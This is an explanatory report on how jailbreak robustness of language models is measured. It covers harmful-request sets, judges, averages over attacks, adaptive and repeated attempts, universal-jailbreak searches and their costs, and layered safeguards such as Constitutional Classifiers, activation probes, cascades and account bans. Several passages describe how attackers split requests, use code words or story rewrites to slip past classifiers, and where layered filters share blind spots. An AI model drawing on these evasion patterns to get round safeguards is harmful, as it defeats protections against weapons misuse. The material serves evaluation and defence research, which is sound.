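After one form of consistency training, Phi-4-reasoning resisted every prepared attack, an attack success rate of 0%, but an adaptive attacker succeeded on 15% of requests. The rate depends on the harmful requests in the test, the judge that decides whether an answer helps with them, the attacks, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker adapts, so it means very little without these details.

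Robustness was easier to measure in programs that recognise images. Researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel by a tiny amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255, and counted an attack as successful if the program then mislabelled the image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models are harder to test in almost every respect. An attacker can type anything, so nobody can define the set of inputs that a test should cover. Whether an attack succeeded depends on a judgement about harm. Automated search works less well on text than on pixels, and when they wrote the paper, people still found the most effective attack prompts more reliably than software did.

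Companies also change hosted models without announcing it, so two teams may test different systems under the same name. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test changed from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that companies were modifying their safeguards. A robustness figure should therefore include the date of the test. Comparing figures also requires a shared method, but *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

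Rando and colleagues are pessimistic, because even the image problem, which is clearly defined, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They acknowledge a contrary view that jailbreaks may be the simpler problem, because a safeguard only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context, while an image classifier has to label every kind of picture correctly. That might make a defence easier to build, but it doesn't make it easier to test, since someone still has to recognise the behaviour. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow problems with exact definitions. The Purple Problem, which bans a single word, is one.

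### Choosing the requests and judging the answers

FAR.AI's test of leading models in summer 2026 shows how much work goes into the first two choices. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half state a harmful aim openly, and the other half are technical requests that would be harmful whatever reason the person gave.

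The technical half avoids a common flaw in such collections: requests that sound innocent once the harmful purpose is left out. FAR.AI gives the example of asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. Without the mention of a crowd, this is a question many people ask for lawful reasons. A test full of such requests would count many ordinary answers as jailbreaks. Two outside experts therefore checked whether someone could make each technical request sound innocent without changing its substance. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more with legitimate ones.

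FAR.AI also gave each model every request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a harmful answer to one request. Grok 4.5 did so at least once for 15 of the 360 requests. So when a jailbreak later succeeded on most of the requests in a domain, nearly all of that success was due to the jailbreak.

Most studies now use another language model as the judge, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the target may fool the judge too. A defence can also resemble the judge so closely that the test becomes circular. In the extreme case, a developer uses the same judge as an output filter. The filter then blocks everything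 the judge would have counted, and the defence gets a perfect score even if the judge misses half of the dangerous answers.

FAR.AI counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it passed three automated ratings. These measured how fully the answer complied, whether it addressed the actual request, and how many harmful details it contained from a list prepared for that request. To check the system, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. After they reviewed the disagreements, the system matched their labels 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6% of all real jailbreaks and a third of those in biology.

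These misses matter because FAR.AI required a technique to work on at least 75% of a domain's requests. If the software missed 23.6% of successes for every technique, one that actually worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fail. The effect is probably smaller, because FAR.AI's check used roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers from the two weaker models, whereas a very effective technique produces mostly flagged ones. Still, the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high. The miss rate for well-defended models is unknown because the 200 answers FAR.AI checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks.

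Neither the software nor the human labellers tested whether the instructions would work. The labellers were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology, and they looked for specific detail that seemed usable. Rando and colleagues observe that ordinary people are bad at telling whether instructions for a bomb would produce one that explodes. A "success" in most jailbreak studies therefore means an answer that looks dangerous to a non-specialist, which differs from the capability gain that the severity scales are meant to measure.

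### Averages over many attacks

A company might test its model against 30 published attacks and report the average success rate. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge for each. They used AI agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working programs.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.13%. That is the rate to expect from an attacker who picks one of the 30 published attacks at random and never tries another. Fifteen of the attacks never worked on the model, but one worked on 82% of requests and another on 51%. An attacker who tried all 30 would therefore succeed on at least 82% of requests.

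GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%, with six attacks at zero and one at 94%. That last attack scored zero on GPT-OSS-120B, so a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was perfectly safe and GPT-5.1 almost defenceless. Fang and colleagues recommend testing with a small but varied set of attacks, and it makes sense to publish the highest result along with the average. Newer models have since replaced most of the ten tested, so the figures are better evidence about averages than about current safeguards.

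Measured robustness also depends on how well the tester implements the attack. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from each attack's paper alone with versions that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and one attack's rate rose by almost 49 percentage points. A model may therefore seem robust because the tester implemented the attack poorly, and a defender testing their own product has little incentive to notice.

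Across their copies of the 30 attacks, the average signed difference between the reproduced and published success rates was only 0.26 percentage points, partly because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Ignoring direction, the typical difference was 5.7 points, and the largest was 20.

### Attackers who adapt

Public collections of jailbreak prompts go out of date quickly, because companies patch the exact wording that circulates. FAR.AI expected word-for-word copies to work less well for this reason, so it rewrote most of the techniques it borrowed. If the prompts in an old public collection have a 0% success rate against a model, its safeguard may be robust, or its developer may have trained it on that collection.

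Adaptive attacks are a much harder test than fixed attacks, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.) showed with twelve defences. The original evaluations of such defences may have been accurate for the attacks they used. But real attackers get to see the defence before choosing an attack, so results against fixed attacks matter less.

Using feedback from the target doesn't by itself make an attack an adequate test of a safeguard. In Fang and colleagues' data, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's answers had the highest average success of any search method, at 60%. They succeeded 71.5% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 45% for attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best, but on GPT-5.1 they succeeded only 27% of the time, compared with 51%. This may be partly because a plain refusal gives the attacker little to learn from. These were also general-purpose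 methods. An attacker who studies a particular defence and designs an attack around its weaknesses has an advantage that no ready-made program can offer, so running such a program doesn't meet the demand for adaptive testing.

### What happens after a hundred attempts?

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

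1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes single-attempt success rates for jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical requests. Putting these rates into the formula gives:

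| Independent attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | Gemini 4 Neon, chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 25% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 200 | 94% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

If a safeguard stops 98.6% of attempts, by this calculation an attacker has an even chance of beating it within 50 tries, which a program could make in minutes. Only the first row of the table was measured, and the others were calculated by assuming that each attempt's outcome is independent of the rest.

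The independence assumption often fails because some requests are harder to unlock than others. Suppose two models each fail on 1.4% of attempts. The first has a 1.4% chance of failing on every request, while the second has a 2.8% chance on half of the requests and never fails on the other half. After 200 attempts at each request, the first model has failed on 94% of them and the second on about 50%, which is the most it can reach. The average single-attempt rate doesn't show this difference. When the chance of failure varies between requests, the formula overestimates the share of requests that repeated attempts will unlock.

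The chance of success also depends on who is trying. In one set of results from Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% worked. About three quarters of the participants never broke a model, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% figure is therefore far too high for a typical participant and probably far too low for a few experts.

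Attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts are better than their earlier ones. But a company that monitors its users may close an account after a run of suspicious requests, so the hundredth attempt may never happen. According to iAfrica, a news site that based its report on TechCrunch's, the tracker's results show that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. iAfrica's report gives no figures for how much they weaken.

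Several researchers have measured the effect of repetition directly. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled models' answers again and again and recorded the share of requests on which every sample was safe. For harmful requests with no jailbreak, or with a weak one, that share fell slowly, roughly as

C × k^(−ν)

where C and ν are constants that depend on the model and the attack. If ν were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need a hundred times as many attempts to cut the share of surviving requests to a tenth. A strong attack on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, added a factor that shrinks exponentially with k, so the remaining requests gave way much faster. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slow pattern even under attack.

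Halder and colleagues explain both patterns by the requests that the model is most likely to answer safely. If the model answers some requests safely almost every time, repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy requests and then make slow progress on the rest. If an attack gives even the safest request a fixed chance of getting an unsafe answer, each further attempt succeeds on a similar fraction of the remaining requests, much as in the simple formula.

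Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this account. He tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters by making small random changes to harmful prompts, and found that ν rises with the number of attempts. The rapid drop at the end may also be an artefact of the test, because any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once only that one is left, its survival falls exponentially. A longer list would probably contain harder requests and delay the drop. Biroli's own model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt, predicted the results for 10,000. In most of his experiments he altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which a customer of a hosted model can't do, but the same structure appeared when he altered characters in the text.

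A developer's estimates depend heavily on which account is right. If Biroli is right, a developer who tests 100 attempts and extends the curve with a fixed ν would overestimate how many requests the model would still refuse after 10,000. Applying the simple formula to an average rate would instead lead the developer to underestimate that number. It is safer to test at the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make and publish the results for each request. Neither study tested a current hosted product with several layers of safeguards, so nobody should apply their constants to GPT-6.2 Astra.

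### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

FAR.AI counted reusable attack techniques rather than single answers. It built a toolkit of 67 components, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The components include ways of framing a request, additions that make a refusal less likely, changes of format, and fixed follow-up messages. They combine into more than 100 million attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

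Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests for each model would have cost too much, so every attack had to qualify in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. FAR.AI tried the attack on 8 requests from the domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required success on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

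The early stages rarely discard a good attack by bad luck. An attack that truly works 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing the first stage. The results for the four models were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of a find by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
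| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that qualified on the two weaker models, from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains. But they did best in the same domains as the random attacks, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates. Random search seems to be an easy way to find out where a safeguard is weak, but a poor way to measure how weak it is against an experienced attacker.

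A technique counts as universal here if it reaches 75% in any one of the five domains. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is misleading on this point. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for biological requests on Grok 4.5 from either set of attacks.

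Biology was generally the best-protected domain. When FAR.AI sent the requests without any jailbreak, all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the biological ones before the model wrote anything. The systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the cyber requests at that stage. Grok's protection in biology was new. The red-teamer's attacks had included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none of them qualified as universal on Grok 4.5, though the newer model was at least as weak in the other four domains. A single score for the whole model would not have shown that protection had improved only in biology.

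### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,650. This is the average cost of finding jailbreaks in bulk. A real attacker may need only one, but would also want to be sure that it worked reliably. Many of the 63 may also be minor variations on one idea, in which case there are fewer than 63 separate weaknesses to find.

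Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who works through the candidates one at a time. He tries each on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. If it survives, he continues until he has tried 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a technique that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. He stops at the first technique that passes. The expected cost is roughly

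price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

where redundancy is a number above 1 if the successful techniques resemble each other. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the candidates survive the first 8 requests, and one candidate in 50 turns out to be universal. The attacker makes 8 attempts on most candidates and another 95 on a tenth of them, or 17.5 on average. Fifty candidates then cost about $44, or $88 if the redundancy is 2.

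With FAR.AI's measured values, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. If he skipped the quick check and ran the full test on every candidate, he would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and roughly $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues also varied the other assumptions, and the models always came out in the same order, so the order is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

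These figures all assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include the price of queries, but not the labour of building the tools or any trouble from closed accounts. FAR.AI says they measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices. The $58 figure isn't directly comparable to the $2 million that Apple offers for an iPhone exploit, because that offer also reflects scarcity and the value of the target. The figures can be used to compare models that FAR.AI tested in the same way.

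### What does finding nothing prove?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 random attacks, but the true rate could be slightly above zero. If a fraction r of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − r)^1000, which is about 5% for r = 0.3%. The result therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. The Wilson interval, which FAR.AI uses for its counts, gives a limit of just under 0.4%.

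The result doesn't rule out a rate of 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million attacks, so that rate would leave more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks for an attacker to find. The true number may well be zero, but a sample of 1,000 can't establish that.

FAR.AI converts the same limit into a dollar cost. If at most about 3 attacks in 1,000 work, someone who draws them at random will need more than 300 tries on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost more than $14,200. This is a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. The figure is identical for every model and domain in which FAR.AI found no attack that worked, even though its formula includes each model's own prices. It looks more like the most the test could detect than a separate estimate for each model, and it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

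The 500 expert-guided attacks are stronger evidence, although the same arithmetic doesn't apply to them because they aren't a random sample. More than three quarters of them worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none did on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference that large can't be due to chance or to an imperfect judge. None worked as universal jailbreaks on the same two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

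However, FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a target and revise the prompt, because such a search was too expensive to run across so many attacks and requests. Every attack was fixed in advance, including the follow-up messages, which were the same whatever the model answered. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Fixed attacks were enough to break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the omission hardly affects their results. But the test lacked the attacks most likely to succeed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI therefore treats its results as a check against a minimum standard, and both models could pass that check and still be broken by an expert who spent a week studying their defences.

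## What do classifiers and other added layers contribute?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested both models together with the classifiers their developers run around them. Those classifiers may be much of the reason it found none. In a test that Anthropic published in February 2025, a Claude model blocked 14% of a large set of jailbreak prompts without classifiers and more than 95% with them.

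### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic's method, Constitutional Classifiers, starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The list for chemical weapons names harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the harmless categories are essential for limiting over-refusal. A classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

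Anthropic turns the rules into a filter in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, and then answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. Anthropic trains two language models on the labelled examples, one to judge prompts and one to judge answers. It adds ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms.
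4. In use, the input classifier screens each prompt. The output classifier updates its score after every token of the answer and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

The company that forbids paper aeroplanes might have rules that ban folding instructions but allow questions about lift. If an output classifier stopped an answer at the third fold, the user would already have seen the first two.

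Like a model trained to refuse, a classifier learns its boundary from examples. But it isn't trained to follow the customer's instructions, so it avoids the conflict of objectives that Wei and colleagues described. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

### What the 2025 version achieved

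For the automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at chemical-weapons questions. According to Anthropic's announcement, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on. Anthropic had first discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, so the 86% is the success rate for a selection of strong attacks. The attacks were also static, although some targeted classifiers in general.

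The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic had tuned for robustness above all, refused about 44% of traffic and was useless as a product.

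Anthropic also measured what each layer of the prototype added, using a sample of prompts from people it had paid to attack the system:

| Safeguards switched on | Share of prompts that worked |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even with no safeguards, most prompts failed, probably because the attackers had softened their questions so much that an honest answer contained little harmful detail. Refusal training stopped one in eight of the prompts that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped six in seven of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of what remained. These shares overstate the classifiers' usefulness, since the prototype also blocked so much legitimate traffic, but they still suggest that refusal training did little against people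 who were trying to get past it.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The 2025 classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers exploited the separation. Some split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to put back together. Others got the model to answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

Disguises like these make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance even less.

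Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, replaces the earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. For example, an answer about folding a napkin looks innocent unless it is read with the prompt, which says that "napkin" means "aeroplane". When people attacked both systems, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt as the pair, but it took 50% more compute to run.

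Anthropic reduced the compute needed by using a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything and sends about a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each leads only to a second check. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4.

The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. The main model already computes activations for every token as it writes. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

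z = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and z is the harmfulness score. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, much like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. In training, Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. An external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the external classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked.

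| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old pair | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The advertised 40-fold reduction in computation is for the final system relative to Anthropic's own exchange classifier. Relative to the rebuilt old pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

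The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rebuilt version of the old classifier pair refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with an earlier 0.38% from a different test. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The technical paper counts all flagged queries in the 0.05%, though Anthropic describes them as refusals of harmless queries. Some were presumably real attacks, so the false-alarm rate may be lower. The new design's clearest improvement is that it costs less to run.

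### Similar layers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers against cyber misuse: refusal training, safety classifiers around the model, and later analysis to detect and disrupt attackers. Since GPT-5.6, some of the classifiers have read the model's activations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. The model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

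OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests run without the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of defense. It also cautions that the fixed prompts were designed to break earlier models, which makes older models look worse than newer ones.

OpenAI has also used a cascade, but with a different first stage. For GPT-5, a fast classifier checked only whether a conversation concerned biology, and a slower one then judged whether it was dangerous. A question about viruses would go on to the second check whether it came from a student or a terrorist, but a terrorist who hid that the conversation was about biology might escape both checks.

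Google has deployed probes in Gemini to guard against cyber misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that very long prompts were a major obstacle. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden among harmless code. The prompts were up to a million tokens long, so a short harmful request barely changed the average.

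Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt catches these attacks, but in a million-token prompt, a high score on any one token can raise a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers instead chose to average the scores over windows of ten tokens and take the highest average. This probe missed 3% of the hidden attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

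They then sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the cases where the probe's output was uncertain, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than the model's final output, because an attacker has less control over internal activations. But in Google's tests, the chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The two systems aren't directly comparable, because Google's probe covers only prompts and Anthropic's also covers answers.

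### Bans, identity checks and trusted access

Besides using classifiers to check individual exchanges, a company can act against the user. In the system card, OpenAI says it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow down anyone seeking help with known biological and chemical weapons through its general products. It worries less about a single answer getting through because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps.

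Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 10% chance that the company closes the account. Without bans, an attacker who tries 200 times succeeds at least once with a probability of 87%. With bans, his chance of succeeding before he loses the account is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

If an attacker needs three separate successes from the same account, his chance falls below 0.1%. With a universal jailbreak, he needs to succeed only once, because he can then use the same technique to get the rest of the answers.

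He can also open more accounts. With ten accounts, his chance of at least one success rises from 9% to 62%. Bans therefore work much better if the company checks identities, so that a banned user can't return under another name.

Identity checks also help with dual-use requests, where the prompt doesn't show whether the user is an attacker or a defender. OpenAI limits Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and will later give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to trusted partners for much the same reason. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

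Someone can still steal a trusted user's account, or a trusted user can go beyond the approved purpose. OpenAI's threat model includes both risks. OpenAI also warns that an attacker can combine permitted steps from several sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. A system that judges each conversation separately would miss this, so OpenAI has given its monitoring of high-risk users more context.

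### Three layers that each miss one attack in ten

Suppose a company has three layers, each of which checks every request and misses 10% of attacks. If their failures were independent, the share of attacks that got past all three would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose a certain disguise defeats all three layers, and that 1% of attacks use it. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 9.1% of the other attacks. The combined miss rate is

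0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%

This is more than ten times the rate for independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared blind spot:

| Attacks that defeat every layer | Combined miss rate of three layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

A fourth layer with the same 1% blind spot would reduce the combined rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%. These averages also assume that attackers don't know which disguise works, and an attacker who finds it gets through every time.

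Published results suggest that real layers miss some of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the system. Two external classifiers trained on the same kind of data gave more similar scores than a probe and an external classifier did. Combining the probe with the better external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no compute. A new layer seems to help most when it uses different information from the existing ones.

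But a probe and a classifier can still miss the same attacks. In Google's tests, its chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks. If their failures were independent, 0.7% of these attacks would get past both. When the attacks were rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. If their failures were still independent, 8.8% would get past both, about twelve times as many, and positively correlated failures would raise that figure. The two detectors also depend on the same model, since the probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

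Layers can also fail together because of ordinary software bugs. During Anthropic's first large test with human attackers, the output classifier worked, but a bug in the software that should have stopped flagged answers let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

In a cascade, by contrast, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so any attack the first stage misses gets through. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the cascade misses 11.8%, more than either stage alone. In return, it raises fewer false alarms. Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system refuses 0.05%, fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. A cascade mainly reduces the computation one layer needs, so a company shouldn't count its stages as separate layers of defence.

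### When almost everyone is innocent

Each added layer that can block a request also wrongly blocks some innocent ones, which the multiplication of miss rates above doesn't account for. These false alarm rates roughly add up, so three independent layers that each wrongly block 0.5% of innocent requests together block about 1.5%.

Even a low false-positive rate matters because almost all traffic is innocent. Suppose ten of every million coding requests are real attacks, and a detector catches nine of them. The table shows the results at three published false-positive rates. The last is Anthropic's refusal rate for a different subject, assuming every refusal was a mistake.

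| False-alarm rate | Innocent requests blocked per million | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (Google's chosen probe) | 7,000 | 0.13% |
| 0.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier) | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.05% (Constitutional Classifiers++) | 500 | 1.8% |

Even in the best case, more than 98% of the blocked requests are innocent, so closing an account after a single block would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. It makes more sense to look for accounts that set off the classifiers repeatedly, as Anthropic has proposed.

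When Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are so rare. With 100,000 innocent requests for every attack, those weights still make one missed attack count about as much as 10,000 wrongly blocked requests. If attacks were ten times as common, it would count only as much as 1,000. The right threshold therefore depends on how common attacks are, which a company can only estimate because it doesn't see the attacks it misses.

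False alarms also mostly affect a few groups of people. Google's chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. If the probe alone decided what to block, a security researcher who asked 20 such questions a day would be blocked more than once a day on average. A refusal rate averaged over all users doesn't show this. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security, and Anthropic accepted similar interruptions when it gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin.

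### Does a filter's success count as success for refusal?

One view is that added layers count towards solving jailbreaking, because the goal is to stop attackers from getting dangerous help from the product. Chrome's sandbox is also a separate layer, and people don't say Chrome failed when the sandbox stops an attack that got through the page-handling code. On this view, either the model or a classifier can block the request, as long as the classifier is always on and legitimate users can still do their work.

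The other answer is no, because the model underneath may be as easy to jailbreak as before. Classifiers protect only the subjects they were built for, and everything else depends mostly on the model's own refusals. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers. A filter less capable than the model it guards may also miss a disguised request that the model can understand. A filter's success is little evidence that training can teach a model to refuse reliably. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is more relevant to that question, although it still leaves about one request in twelve unrefused.

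The first answer seems right for a claim about a hosted product, and the second for a claim about a model. Probes make the two kinds of claim harder to separate, because they block answers by using information from the model's own activations that refusal training left unused.

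## How long do skilled testers need to defeat the best-defended models?

In spring 2026, testers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in about six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Reported times for other tests range from ten minutes to several thousand hours. These times aren't all comparable, because some count how long one expert or team worked before succeeding, while others add up the hours of everyone who took part, including the many who made no progress.

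Anthropic published the earliest large totals in February 2025, along with its Constitutional Classifiers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed that December. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives individual times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is the main source for the summer of 2026.

| Date | Model and subject | Testers and access | Time | Result | Reported by |
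|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers; weapons | 183 outsiders competing for bounties | Over 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with improved classifiers; chemical weapons | 339 members of the public | About 3,700 hours in total | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
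| 2025 | Two unnamed models, six months apart | AISI's experts | 10 minutes, then 7 hours | Both jailbroken | Davies |
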